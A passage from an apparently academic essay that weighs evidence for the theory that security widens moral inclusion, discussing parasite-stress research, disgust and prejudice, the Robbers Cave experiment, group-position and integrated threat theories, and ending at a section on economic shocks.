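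Clarke also criticises the focus on men hunting and fighting. Hunter-gatherer women give birth every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees, and their children depend on others for food for about fifteen years. Mothers would have needed help from grandmothers, older children and unrelated group members. Clarke suggests that morality may have begun with this shared care and later extended to strangers. She concedes that her account might make little difference to Buchanan and Powell's predictions, because parental care also depends on circumstances and parents can be ruthless towards anyone who threatens a child. But her account does give more weight to whether people were well cared for as children.

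### Harsh enough, but not too harsh

Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, finds tensions in Buchanan and Powell's use of the ancestral environment. Their theory does have competing requirements. Ancestral life must have been harsh for modern safety to count as a great change. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard notes in his review of their book that the switch could have evolved only if there were also milder periods in which inclusion was advantageous.

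Buchanan and Powell's examples of early trade, intermarriage and alliances remove the contradiction but make the theory less precise. If ancestral life included both raids and trading partners, we can't predict anything from a modern society's resemblance to it until we specify which features matter.

### Can parochial altruism become impartial?

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who have defended biomedical means of improving moral behaviour, accept Buchanan and Powell's explanation in part but object that it cannot account for full inclusion. They argue that if human altruism is parochial by nature, as they take Buchanan and Powell to believe, good conditions might make people less hostile to outsiders but could never make them care about everyone equally.

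Buchanan and Powell provide some support for the charge. They cite studies in which oxytocin, a hormone that affects empathy, increased both altruism within groups and exclusion of outsiders, and infer that the two have a common cause. Choi and Bowles, by contrast, assume in their model that altruism and tolerance are separate traits, so the model cannot show that they are separate in real people.

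Buchanan and Powell's answer relies on what they call open-ended normativity, the ability to examine the norms one follows, revise them and act on the revision. A person who feels no sympathy for foreigners may still conclude that being foreign is a poor reason to let someone starve, and vote accordingly. Gibbard largely accepts that such reasoning affects history, but he points out that people can also revise their norms for the worse. He asks why some moral thoughts convince people and others don't, and suggests that part of the answer is the force of the question "How would you feel if it were done to you?"

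If the answer works, reasoning explains the last and most demanding part of inclusion, and safety only creates an opportunity for it. The theory then offers little basis for predicting whether secure people will listen to the argument, especially if nobody can make them.

### A luxury good for those who need it least

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, accepts much of what Buchanan and Powell say about safety and uses it to argue against them. Countries with severe poverty and ethnic violence most need people to treat outsiders decently. If inclusion is a luxury good, these countries are also the least able to achieve it, and evolutionary conservatives would be right about the places where inclusion matters most.

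Buchanan and Powell can reply that better farming or medicine can break the spiral. Sauer also grants that something other than inclusive attitudes could start the process. The two sides disagree mainly about what to rely on.

Sauer would rely on institutions that work regardless of how people feel. Millions of people cooperate through markets to make even simple things like pens, though few of them know or care about one another. Elections give an ambitious politician a reason to serve the majority. Sauer accepts that markets may also make people fairer to strangers, but he considers this a welcome by-product because the cooperation does not depend on it.

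He also recommends trying to reduce disgust instead of trying to increase empathy. Revulsion at interracial couples has faded in many places, and he doubts that greater sympathy was a major cause. He argues that disgust changes easily even when conditions are bad. That claim is doubtful if, as Buchanan and Powell believe, disgust is one of the emotions through which threat produces exclusion.

The institutional proposal is more persuasive, especially for poor and divided countries that cannot wait to become rich. But markets reward people who have something to sell, and elections protect people whose votes count. Neither does much for animals or future generations, and Sauer's approach gives the least help to those whose interests matter but who have no economic usefulness or political power.

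### How to tell a switch from a lesson

Researchers can't observe past selection, so they have to look for features of living people that an evolved mechanism would explain better than learning or rational caution. One such feature is a sensitive period, a stage of development when an experience has a stronger and more lasting effect than it would at another age. The water flea has a short one and cannot change its body afterwards. Clarke thinks Buchanan and Powell would do better to compare exclusive morality with a trait that can turn on and off throughout life. But Buchanan and Powell say people detect threat cues during development, which implies that danger in childhood should matter more than the same danger at fifty.

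Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014) tested something close to this in *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*. They ran sharing experiments with children and adults after wars in Georgia and Sierra Leone. People affected by war between the ages of about seven and twenty became more egalitarian towards their own group, but not towards others. There was no measurable effect in younger children and only a weak one in older adults.

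This is evidence against pure calculation, because people who were only calculating would adjust to the danger at any age and relax when it passed. But it does not rule out ordinary learning, because people also acquire accents most easily when young, and no one thinks selection favoured particular accents. And the war had increased solidarity within the group, which is different from making people deny moral standing to outsiders.

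Another sign of an evolved switch would be a response to specific cues. A mechanism that evolved to deal with ancestral dangers should react more strongly to a stranger's rash than to a stranger's bad driving, even where the driving is more likely to kill. Researchers have pursued this idea furthest with disease. In a different kind of test, Olsson, Ebert and colleagues (2005), in *The Role of Social Groups in the Persistence of Learned Fear*, showed Black and White Americans photographs of faces and paired some of the faces with mild electric shocks. After the shocks stopped, participants' fear of faces from their own race faded, but their fear of faces from the other race persisted. It persisted less in people who had dated across racial lines, so experience mattered too. Race is also an unlikely ancestral cue, because people who travelled on foot would seldom have met anyone whose ancestors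 came from another continent.

The strongest evidence for an evolved switch would be a response that continues after the person knows the cue is false. Reactions to propaganda cannot settle the question, because a rational person who believed the propaganda would also be afraid. Mallan, Sax and Lipp (2009) came closer to a test in *Verbal Instruction Abolishes Fear Conditioned to Racial Out-Group Faces*. They used the same shock method to teach participants to fear faces of another race, then told them that there would be no more shocks. The fear disappeared. In similar experiments, fear of snakes and spiders has tended to persist after such assurances.

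This counts against an automatic alarm that goes off regardless of what people know, at least when race is the cue. But these experiments measured brief fear in a laboratory, and Buchanan and Powell's theory concerns a moral outlook that forms over years. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to follow people exposed to the same danger at different ages, correct their beliefs about it, and then see whether they still denied outsiders moral standing.

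### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Evidence that people in safe societies were more inclusive could lead us to wrong predictions about new conditions if we do not know which features of those societies they were responding to. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which takes them to the sea on a dark beach but may take them to a hotel car park on a developed one. Someone who knew only that hatchlings had always found the sea would wrongly predict that they would find it on the developed beach too.

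The explanations' predictions differ less for worsening conditions than for improving ones. Brownstein and Kelly warn that climate change could be disastrous for moral progress, because it threatens people's material security and will also produce dramatic signs of hardship. An evolved alarm, learning from painful experience, and deliberate calculation could each make people less welcoming in those circumstances.

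These explanations give different predictions for an AI-empowered elite that is safe behind automated police. If exclusion is an evolved response to cues, the elite might recoil from a crowded, sickly or idle population that could not hurt them, and accurate information about the danger might not help much. If people learn whom to trust, the upbringing of the elite's children matters more. According to Clarke, children come to trust the kind of people who give them what they want, but machines might provide most of what these children want. If exclusion is rational caution, the elite should relax once it is protected. It would then have less reason to harm the population, but no new reason to support it.

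## Does disease make people hostile to outsiders?

Researchers have tested the evolutionary account of exclusion more thoroughly for disease than for most other threats. Buchanan and Powell count disease among the conditions that favoured exclusive morality. If they are right, people should withdraw from outsiders in response to infection itself, beyond any response to poverty or danger in general. The evidence for this looked strong around 2012 but looks much weaker now.

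### How avoiding people could protect against infection

Antibodies work only after germs have entered the body. Animals can also avoid infection by keeping away from germs, which is presumably why sheep avoid grass soiled with their own dung. The psychologist Mark Schaller calls the human version the behavioural immune system. In *The “Behavioral Immune System”*, in Scientific American, he describes it as a set of psychological mechanisms that detect signs of nearby parasites and respond to them, and likens it to preventive medicine. ("Parasite" here includes viruses and bacteria as well as worms.) The main emotion involved is disgust, which makes people recoil from open sores and rotting meat even if they know nothing about germs.

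Schaller and his colleagues showed participants slides of people who were sneezing or had pox or skin lesions. Afterwards, the participants' white blood cells produced more of a protein involved in inflammation when exposed to bacterial material. Slides of someone pointing a gun at the viewer had no such effect. The body therefore seems to distinguish infection from other dangers, but the experiment did not measure attitudes.

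Fincher and Thornhill (2012), in *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality*, connect disease to outsiders by arguing that people and their parasites evolve against each other locally, so people's defences work best against local strains. They cite a study that found at least 124 distinct, highly localised strains of a single parasite in Peru and Bolivia, and another that found different immune defences in neighbouring Sudanese villages. A visitor from the next valley might carry something that barely affects her but kills the people she visits. She might also be unaware of the local rules about washing or preparing food, some of which prevent infection.

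People who did fall ill needed others to feed and nurse them. Among the Shiwiar, an Amazonian people without ready access to modern medicine, such care has been a major factor in survival. Fincher and Thornhill conclude that where disease was common, people did better if they stayed near their birthplace, invested in their own group and avoided outsiders. Where disease was rare, the benefits of contact with outsiders would have outweighed the risk of infection. They propose that people evolved to adjust these behaviors to the local level of infection. This parasite-stress theory, like Buchanan and Powell's theory, is a claim of adaptive plasticity.

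The theory links disease to both loyalty to relatives and hostility to strangers, but the first link could exist without the second. The need for nursing when sick would explain why people in unhealthy places are loyal to their relatives, but it gives them no reason to dislike strangers. Evidence that disease goes with loyalty therefore doesn't show that it also goes with hostility.

### A strong correlation with family and religion

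Fincher and Thornhill compared countries by how much infectious disease they had and how closely their people kept to their own group. For disease, they combined the World Health Organization's estimates of healthy years lost to infection with the number of cases of diseases that spread between people. For closeness to the group, they combined the strength of family ties with several measures of religiosity, drawn largely from the World Values Survey.

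Across 65 countries, the correlation was 0.71, which means the two measures share about half their variation (0.71 squared). That is very high for social science. Across American states, the correlation was 0.66. The correlation across countries persisted when Fincher and Thornhill controlled for national income, or for civil liberties and how widely resources were distributed.

But someone can live with her grandmother, pray every day and be friendly to foreigners. Fincher and Thornhill did not directly measure hostility in this analysis. They assumed that religiosity is associated with dislike of outsiders or preference for insiders, citing a few studies in which more religious people were more prejudiced against non-believers or more generous to fellow believers.

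Their most interesting test separates diseases by how people catch them. People catch Lyme disease only from animals, so avoiding foreigners doesn't protect against it. As the theory predicts, diseases that pass between people had correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 with family ties and religiosity, while diseases caught only from animals had correlations of −0.17 to 0.17.

This evidence is less powerful because the two kinds of disease differ in more than how they spread. The diseases that pass between people include measles, cholera and hookworm, which governments can suppress with vaccines, clean water and sewers. A country with a lot of cholera probably also has a weak government, and its people may rely on their families for that reason.

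### Why 65 countries are not 65 separate tests

In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton pointed out that societies that inherited a custom from a common source do not provide separate evidence about what causes it. Neighbours also borrow customs from one another and share a climate. If Belgium and the Netherlands both have little disease and weak family ties, adding the Netherlands to a sample that includes Belgium provides much less evidence than adding Zimbabwe would. A standard correlation treats every country as independent evidence, which makes chance patterns look more certain than they are.

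Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, addressed both this problem and the one about weak governments. They suspected that people favour friends and relatives where nobody else will help them in a crisis. In one study, the share of people who would lie in court to help a friend ranged from 5% to 70% across countries. Hruschka and Henrich compared the effect of infection with that of government effectiveness, a World Bank rating of services such as roads, schools, hospitals and courts. They first compared all countries, then controlled for world region, which in effect compared countries with others in their own part of the world.

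The table gives their results as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 for infection would mean that countries one standard deviation higher on infection tend to be half a standard deviation higher on favouritism, if government effectiveness is the same.

| Measure of favouritism | Infection, all countries | Infection, within regions | Government, all countries | Government, within regions |
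|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism (72 countries) | 0.34 | −0.01 | −0.47 | −0.52 |
| In-group favouritism (121 countries) | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.72 | −0.75 |
| Strength of family ties (71 countries) | 0.45 | 0.14 | −0.35 | −0.36 |

Among countries in the same region, infection no longer had a statistically significant link with any of the three measures, while effective government was still associated with less favouritism on all three. This weakens the case for the parasite-stress theory but doesn't refute it. Disease differs most between regions, so comparing countries within a region discards much of the variation that the theory is supposed to explain. A historical measure of disease was also still linked to family ties. And when Hruschka and Henrich also controlled for each country's main religion, the link between effective government and family ties disappeared.

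Hruschka and Henrich also used the death rates of early European settlers in the colonies to try to show that good government reduces favouritism, and not the reverse. Where many settlers died, colonisers tended to set up systems for extracting wealth rather than institutions that protected property or limited power, and the effects outlasted independence. They think this history could explain why disease and favouritism go together today. However, their method works only if settler deaths are linked to present-day favouritism through government alone. Many settlers died of infectious diseases, so Fincher and Thornhill could reply that the same diseases directly increased favouritism among the local population.

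In *Parasites and politics*, Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) applied a stricter correction to data from 50 countries, accounting for the distance between cultures and how closely their main languages were related. Parasites still predicted several traits, including religiosity, collectivism and traditionalism. But they had no special importance when compared with some other factors that vary with distance from the equator. The number of bird and mammal species in a country predicted traditionalism better than parasites did, and latitude better predicted religiosity and collectivism.

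Living among many kinds of bird is not a plausible cause of traditionalism. Bromham and colleagues concede that parasites might still be the real cause, since researchers have probably counted birds more accurately than parasites. They object to using national comparisons as evidence that parasites are the cause, and I find this objection convincing. Better data on the same few dozen countries would not help much, because hot countries would still tend to have more parasites, more birds and a different history from cold ones.

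Small societies can be better evidence than modern nations because their conditions were closer to those in which people evolved. Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld's *Pathogens and Politics* used ethnographic records of such societies and reported that parasites predicted authoritarian rule. The study could control for famine and warfare, and so separate disease from other threats in a way that many national studies cannot. But Bromham and colleagues note that about half the variables in the standard collection of such records show the influence of shared ancestry or location. Authoritarian rule is also not a direct measure of hostility to outsiders, since a chief who is harsh to his own people can still welcome travellers.

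### Do people who fear germs avoid foreigners?

Even a sound correlation between countries would not show whether the individuals who worry about infection are the ones who avoid outsiders. Jason Faulkner and colleagues tested this directly in studies published in 2004. They found that people who felt vulnerable to disease expressed more xenophobia, and that reminders of disease increased it. Carlos Navarrete and Daniel Fessler reported similar results in 2006. Fincher and Thornhill treat both sets of findings as central support for their theory.

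Later work on immigration used better samples. In *The Behavioral Immune System Shapes Political Intuitions* (2017), the political scientists Aarøe, Petersen and Arceneaux conducted a meta-analysis and then tested nationally representative samples, including in the United States. They found that people who are more easily disgusted are more opposed to immigration. They argue that mechanisms that evolved to protect people from disease now lead them, without their awareness, to avoid contact with other groups. Aarhus University's *The immune system may explain skepticism towards immigrants* describes the association between immigrants and infection as a misperception, and Petersen thinks it makes debate difficult because people may not know that they are worried about infection.

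The usual explanation for such a misperception is the argument about false alarms that Buchanan and Powell also use. Applied to disease, it implies that the mind should treat almost any unusual appearance as a sign of infection, as a smoke detector reacts to burnt toast. People who are quick to see sickness should then also be more prejudiced against people who look unusual. Psychologists relied on this idea for years without testing it directly. Van Leeuwen, Jaeger and colleagues tested it with 1,450 Americans in *The smoke-detector principle of pathogen avoidance* (2025).

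Participants looked at photographs of faces and judged whether each person was sick. Some of the people in the photographs really were unwell, because researchers had injected them with a bacterial toxin. To measure how readily each participant saw sickness, van Leeuwen and colleagues used a quantity called the decision criterion. If H is the share of sick faces that someone calls sick, A is the share of healthy faces she calls sick, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then:

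c = −½ × (z(H) + z(A))

Someone with a low criterion readily judges people to be sick. Suppose that Ann and Ben each assess 10 sick and 10 healthy people. Ann calls 8 of the sick people and 5 of the healthy people sick, while Ben calls 5 of the sick people and 2 of the healthy people sick. Ann's criterion is −0.42 and Ben's is +0.42. They are equally good at telling the sick from the healthy, but Ann raises more than twice as many false alarms. On the smoke-detector account, Ann should be more prejudiced than Ben.

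In the actual study, people like Ann were hardly more prejudiced than people like Ben. Van Leeuwen and colleagues measured prejudice towards people who were obese or elderly, or who had a missing limb or a facial birthmark. The correlations with the criterion ranged from 0.01 to −0.05, whereas the theory predicts clearly negative ones. After they controlled for sex, only the result for birthmarks was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they also controlled for how readily participants judged faces to be criminals'.

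The average criterion was also about 0.3, so the typical participant leaned towards calling people healthy, whereas an oversensitive alarm would produce the opposite bias. But a wrong answer in an online task has no consequences, and someone who judges a stranger healthy may still prefer not to share a cup with him.

In the same study, disgust predicted prejudice better than false alarms did. People who said they were easily disgusted were more prejudiced against 8 of the 13 groups van Leeuwen and colleagues asked about, including immigrants, homeless people, drug addicts and gay men. But the relationship can be very weak. For obese people, the raw correlation was 0.06, which amounts to less than half a percent of the variation. Easily disgusted people were also *less* prejudiced against the elderly, although old age is one of the conditions that are supposed to set off false alarms about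 disease.

### Infection or foreignness?

If easily disgusted people tend to oppose immigration, there are at least two possible reasons. They may react to foreigners as such, or they may react to signs of infection and believe that foreigners are more likely to be infected. Only the first would mean that hostility to outsiders evolved as part of the defence against disease.

Florian van Leeuwen and Michael Bang Petersen, who also co-wrote the immigration study, tried to separate these possibilities in *The behavioral immune system is designed to avoid infected individuals, not outgroups* (2018). If the defence includes a dedicated response to outsiders, easily disgusted people across cultures should be especially keen to avoid members of another group. The researchers did not find this pattern; people avoided anyone who seemed infected, whatever that person's group. More recent studies,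 for which researchers registered their predictions in advance, have also found mixed or no support for a link between avoiding germs and prejudice, whether against ethnic outgroups or against groups invented for the experiment.

A 2016 survey across 30 nations by Joshua Tybur and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. They distinguished two parts of conservatism, traditionalism (attachment to a group's own norms) and support for hierarchy and barriers between groups. Disease was associated mainly with traditionalism. This makes sense if some traditions, such as rules about food and washing, once helped to prevent infection. People in unhealthy places would then have reason to insist that everyone follow the rules, and they might disapprove of a neighbour who broke them as much as a foreigner who did. Bromham and colleagues' criticism also applies to this survey's comparison between nations,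 because they reanalysed the same measure of traditionalism.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention that cause and effect may also run the other way, because people tolerate germs from those they value. A father will finish his child's half-eaten sandwich but not a stranger's, even if the stranger looks healthier. Some aversion to contact with people who follow foreign norms may therefore reflect how little others value them rather than how infectious they seem. Politicians and activists can also exploit this connection by describing a group they already dislike in the language of disease.

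### When the amount of disease changes

Comparing the same place at different times avoids some of the difficulties of comparing Norway with Nigeria. In *Political Attitudes and Disease Threat*, Brown, Walasek and colleagues (2023) did this for the United States, where infectious disease has declined over the past 60 years. States with more infection were more conservative in the 1960s and 1970s, but the relationship weakened from the 1980s onwards. Among 45,000 Facebook users, regional disease was linked to conservatism only in people over 40.

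Infection in childhood may have a lasting effect on people's politics, which would fit Buchanan and Powell's claim that people detect threat cues as they develop. But America also differed in other ways when older people were growing up, and their parents may have passed on attitudes that had little to do with illness. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the parents' upbringing may matter. Conservatism is also a poor measure of hostility to outsiders, as the survey across 30 nations suggests.

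The COVID-19 pandemic changed the risk of infection much faster, within weeks and in almost every country. People of East Asian appearance reported abuse in many places, which is consistent with the parasite-stress theory but has other possible explanations. It was widely known that the virus was first identified in Wuhan, and some politicians called it the "Chinese virus". Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that when people learn from one another that a group carries disease, this can explain why they avoid the group without assuming an oversensitive alarm. During the pandemic, people also lost their jobs and had to stay at home, either of which might have made them angry at others.

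A better test would be whether people became more hostile to foreigners whom nobody connected with the virus, such as Peruvians in Poland. Researchers would need survey answers from the same people before the pandemic, and would need to check whether hostility grew with local infections or with lost income. Timing also matters because, once the virus was spreading locally, most people were more likely to catch it from their own families and colleagues than from a foreigner. A reaction to infection risk would then have turned people against their own group as well, while a reaction to foreignness would have kept them hostile to outsiders who were no more dangerous than anyone else.

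### What the theory of inclusive morality loses

People avoid those who look ill, and people who are easily disgusted tend to be somewhat more hostile to certain groups, including immigrants. There is much weaker evidence that people evolved to respond to foreigners as carriers of disease, or that differences in disease levels explain why some countries are more inclusive than others.

This evidence does not refute Buchanan and Powell's account, which treats disease as one threat among several, and it has no bearing on how people respond to raids or exploitation. But disease was their best chance of showing that exclusion is a specialised response, because it is the threat for which researchers have explained in most detail what the cues are and why selection would have favoured reacting to them. If a specialised response is doubtful even for disease, it would be unwise to assume one for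 threats that researchers have studied less closely.

Hruschka and Henrich's results fit a looser version of the luxury-good hypothesis, in which people rely less on their own group when courts, hospitals and schools work. This version is close to Inglehart and Welzel's idea of existential security and does not require any danger from outsiders. But Hruschka and Henrich measured favouritism towards relatives, friends and compatriots, which can decline without people coming to care about foreigners.

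Disgust might also affect how elites treat people whose labour they no longer need, because several of the groups that provoke it are fellow citizens, such as homeless people and addicts, who show visible signs of poverty or illness. Good public health care would remove some of these signs, but an elite would have to be willing to pay for it. If people are more disgusted by those they value less, elites might also find a population more repellent once it was no longer useful, even if it was no more infectious than before.

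## Does competition between groups cause prejudice, or the belief that one is threatened?

Unlike the threat of disease, competition arises because two groups want something that only one can have. Realistic conflict theory holds that prejudice grows out of such conflicts over land, jobs, prizes or power. The theory doesn't require an evolved response to threat, since anyone might come to dislike a rival who keeps winning. But much of the evidence comes from surveys in which people who dislike a group also say that it threatens them, and the dislike may have come first.

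### Two teams at a summer camp

The theory's most famous test was a three-week summer camp that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) reports that the researchers recruited 22 boys of about eleven who had never met. All came from stable middle-class families in the same city and were doing well at school, so poverty, ethnic differences or unhappy childhoods could not explain the results. The boys did not know they were in an experiment or that their senior counsellors were researchers who took notes out of sight.

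In the first phase, the boys lived in two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, which soon had their own names, leaders and rules. In the second, the groups competed in a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests. The group that won the tournament would get a trophy, medals and four-bladed knives, and the other would get nothing. At first the winners of a contest gave three cheers for the losers. After losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and fist fights and raids on cabins followed. By the end, neither group wanted anything to do with the other.

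Sherif and his colleagues measured this hostility by asking each boy to name his friends and the boys he most disliked, and to rate both groups using words the boys already used, such as "brave", "sneaky" and "stinkers". They also had the boys gather scattered beans and then estimate, from a briefly projected image, how many each boy had picked up. The image always showed 35 beans, but boys tended to give higher estimates for members of their own group.

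In the third phase, the researchers tried to reconcile the groups. They began by simply bringing the boys together seven times, for example at meals, films and a Fourth of July firecracker session, but the boys traded insults and threw mashed potatoes. The researchers then introduced "superordinate goals", which both groups badly wanted to achieve but neither could achieve alone. They secretly shut off the camp's water at a tank on the mountain and piled boulders over the valve, so that thirsty boys from both groups had to work together to restore it. Later the boys hauled a stalled truck with their tug-of-war rope. Hostility returned after the early successes and faded only after several of these joint tasks.

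| Measure | Rattlers, after competition | Rattlers, after shared goals | Eagles, after competition | Eagles, after shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| "Most disliked" choices that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

The tournament was over before the shared meals and films began, so ending the competition did not end the hostility. The groups became friendlier only when they needed each other, which suggests that mutual need reduced the hostility more than the absence of a threat did. But the researchers had no comparison group that spent the same number of days together without shared goals, so the boys may also have become friendlier because they grew used to each other. The first of the seven meetings was also part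 of the bean contest, which had a five-dollar prize.

### How much did the adults do?

Sherif and colleagues helped turn the boys into enemies. They report that they "juggled" points in events that only staff judged, such as cabin inspections, to keep the scores close. They then made sure that the Eagles won, because two homesick Eagles had already left and the researchers feared that the group would fall apart if it lost. They also timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would find their burnt flag before the Eagles arrived.

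The psychologist Gina Perry, who studied Sherif's records and interviewed former campers and staff, describes more interference. In *The view from the boys* (2014), she reports that the researchers chose athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive, and that staff did not step in when boys bullied one another. She also writes that staff supplied matches for flag burning, whereas in Sherif and colleagues' account one of the Eagles, McGraw, found them.

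Perry also describes an earlier, failed camp in 1953. The boys spent their first days together and made friends before staff divided them into teams. When conflict was slow to develop, some staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one team would blame the other. The boys instead accused the staff of bias, and one boy found a notebook full of observations about the group. The Psychologist describes sportsmanship, reconciliation and help between the teams where Sherif had expected animosity. Australian Book Review's review of Perry's book calls this study "suppressed", but Sherif and colleagues mention in their own book that they had to end it because the boys blamed the camp's administration for the friction.

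The failed camp partly fits realistic conflict theory, because the boys resented the people who were actually frustrating them. But it shows that competing for prizes is not enough to make two groups hate each other, at least when boys in each group have friends in the other. Robbers Cave is good evidence that ordinary boys with no old grudges can become hostile when adults arrange a rivalry and let it continue, but we can't infer from one camp with two groups how often competition has this effect elsewhere.

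Sherif and colleagues also cite a historical example from the psychologist Otto Klineberg. When employers on the American West Coast were short of labour, newspapers described Chinese workers as "thrifty" and "sober". Around the 1860s other groups began to compete with them for jobs, and the descriptions changed to "debased" and "servile". The workers' characters are unlikely to have changed so much. But even the earlier praise was only for their usefulness as workers.

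### Defending a position

At the first baseball game, the loudest insults came from Everett, a Rattler who was not playing. Another Rattler, Harrison, arrived late with an injury and began insulting boys he had never spoken to. Before the two groups met, the Rattlers had already resented hearing other boys play on "their" field. They seem to have been defending something that belonged to the group, and it mattered to them even when they were not playing.

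The sociologist Herbert Blumer had made this idea central to a theory of racial prejudice in 1958. He argued that prejudice is mainly a sense of where one's group should stand in relation to another, and only secondarily a matter of individuals' feelings about one another. On his account, members of a dominant group feel superior, regard the subordinate group as alien, believe they are entitled to certain privileges, and fear that the subordinate group wants those privileges. If a golf club that has always excluded Jews votes to admit them, a member may feel that he has lost something even though he still plays as often as before, on the same course and for the same fee.

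The sociologist Lawrence Bobo, in *Prejudice as Group Position*, notes that Blumer never did sustained empirical research on his theory. Lincoln Quillian tested it in 1995, using a survey of attitudes in the twelve countries that then made up the European Community. He reasoned that a dominant group would feel more threatened where the minority was larger and the economy weaker. Together these two conditions explained most of the differences between countries in average prejudice, while individual characteristics, such as education or job, explained almost none.

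Quillian inferred threat from conditions in each country rather than from what respondents said about their fears. This is an advantage because people who dislike immigrants may exaggerate the danger they pose, but their dislike doesn't bring more immigrants into the country and, if anything, would keep them away. But twelve countries is a very small sample, and those with large minorities and weak economies may have had other things in common.

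Later research on immigration also suggests that people respond to more than their own interests. In 2014 the political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins reviewed about a hundred studies and found that people's personal economic circumstances had little to do with their views on immigration. Concern about the nation's culture, and to a lesser extent its economy, mattered more. In an experiment by Hainmueller and Michael Hiscox, Americans at all skill levels preferred highly skilled immigrants. If workers mainly wanted to protect their own wages, American engineers, for example, should be especially opposed to foreign engineers.

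This finding counts against theories in which people are protecting their own pay, but less against Sherif's or Blumer's, which concern the interests of groups. It does not prove that worries about the nation cause opposition to immigration. Hainmueller and Hopkins themselves called for stronger evidence of this, and people who already dislike immigrants could easily say that immigrants are bad for the country.

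### Threats to goods and to ways of life

Integrated threat theory, which the psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan set out in 2000, combines material and cultural worries. It originally included four kinds of threat. If refugees are about to move into a small town, a resident might fear higher rents, which is a realistic threat, or that the school will stop putting on its Christmas play, which is a symbolic threat to the group's values and way of life. She might dread an awkward conversation with her new neighbours, which the theory calls intergroup anxiety. Or she might hold a negative stereotype, such as that refugees steal, and so expect them to steal from her.

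A "realistic" threat is a threat of tangible harm, whether or not the danger is real. The handbook chapter *Intergroup Threats* (2016) extends the term to include embarrassment and the worry about seeming prejudiced, as well as violence, theft and infection. Later versions of the theory have only realistic and symbolic threats. The broad definition makes it easy to find threats almost anywhere, even where outsiders cannot do serious damage.

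*Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (Riek, Mania and Gaertner, 2006) is a meta-analysis of 95 samples. Each of the five kinds of threat it examined was associated with more negative attitudes towards the outgroup, and the strength of some of these associations depended on the outgroup's status. Part of this pattern may come from the way researchers measure threat. Someone who agrees that refugees are thieves is reporting a threat but also expressing a negative attitude, so we would expect her answers to questions about threat and about attitudes to be related.

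### Which comes first?

A correlation between feeling threatened and disliking a group has at least three possible explanations. Feeling threatened may cause the dislike. The dislike may come first, and people may then find reasons for it. Or something else may cause both, such as a newspaper that portrays the group as dangerous and contemptible.

Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one thing and observing the other. In 2005, Walter Stephan and colleagues had students read descriptions that presented immigrants from Rwanda as a realistic threat, a symbolic threat, both or neither. Students who read about both kinds of threat had the most negative attitudes. Information about threat can therefore produce dislike, at least briefly and towards a group the reader hardly knows.

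Psychologists have also tested the reverse, by creating dislike and then measuring perceived threat. In one experiment, 95 Americans watched a screen for what they thought was a test of attention. The names of two countries that few of them knew, Eritrea and Mauritania, appeared repeatedly, one always with pleasant words and pictures and the other with unpleasant ones, such as rats or snakes. Participants then rated immigrants from the country shown with unpleasant pictures as more threatening. The questions were about things such as jobs and moral values, which were unrelated to the pictures.

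Two further experiments had similar results, but the effect disappeared when participants received information that contradicted their new dislike of the group. People seem to need a believable threat. This kind of conditioning usually has small effects and is much weaker than years of family conversation or political speeches. Participants may also have drawn on stereotypes of immigrants in general when looking for a reason to dislike these ones, though people probably do the same outside the laboratory.

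So perceived threat and prejudice can each increase the other, and *Intergroup Threats* lists negative attitudes among the causes of threat. For example, a man who dislikes his new neighbours might see danger in a group of teenagers on the corner, and then dislike the neighbours more. We can't tell from these experiments how much of the prejudice in a real society began as a response to danger, because researchers created the threat or the dislike themselves. It would help to study changes in danger that prejudice could not have caused, such as a sudden collapse in demand for what a town produces.

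The answer matters for the claim that safety widens moral concern. Removing danger should reduce prejudice if danger causes most of it. But if people mainly cite danger to justify prejudice they already have, they can find another reason when that one stops being believable. Someone who said that immigrants took jobs may, once jobs are plentiful, say that immigrants don't respect women. In the conditioning experiments, contradictory information removed the effect, which is grounds for some optimism. But those participants had acquired their dislike a few minutes earlier and had no reason to defend it.

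### What can threaten people who are safe?

On Blumer's account, powerful people can feel threatened even when nobody can hurt them or take their money. For example, a landowner may feel threatened when his tenants gain the right to vote in a local council he used to control. His house is safe and his rents are unchanged, but he has lost the privilege of deciding for everyone. He might have been fond of his tenants and generous to them for years, as long as they did not ask for a say.

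This is a problem for Buchanan and Powell's theory. If "threat" means violence, disease or economic loss, the landowner faces no threat, yet he may still resist treating his tenants as equals. If it also includes the loss of a privileged position, the theory can explain his resistance, but then inclusion threatens anyone who benefits from exclusion. A powerful group might then feel least threatened where the people below it had stopped demanding equality. Its calm would reflect a secure hierarchy and would not be evidence that the group was about to become more inclusive.

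Automated police could protect an AI-empowered elite from riots, and automated factories could secure its income, but neither would protect its sense of entitlement to rule. A petition for a share of control might feel threatening even if the petitioners had no way to enforce it. Evidence from campers, students and ordinary survey respondents can't show how strongly such an elite would react. But it is a reason not to simply accept an elite's claim that it excludes people because they are dangerous, since the elite may have held them in contempt before it feared them.

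## Do economic shocks turn people against outsiders?

Economists study hardship that people's attitudes could not have caused, because surveys alone cannot settle whether hardship makes people hostile to outsiders. For example, hatred of Jews could not cause a cold summer, so if medieval towns tended to persecute Jews after cold summers, the cold probably helped to cause the persecution.

The effects of most shocks are harder to isolate than those of the weather. American public opinion did not cause Chinese factories to expand, but the American towns that competed with them also differed from other towns in other ways. The effects of banking crises are even harder to isolate, because a country's politics can help cause them.

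### A warning from the price of cotton

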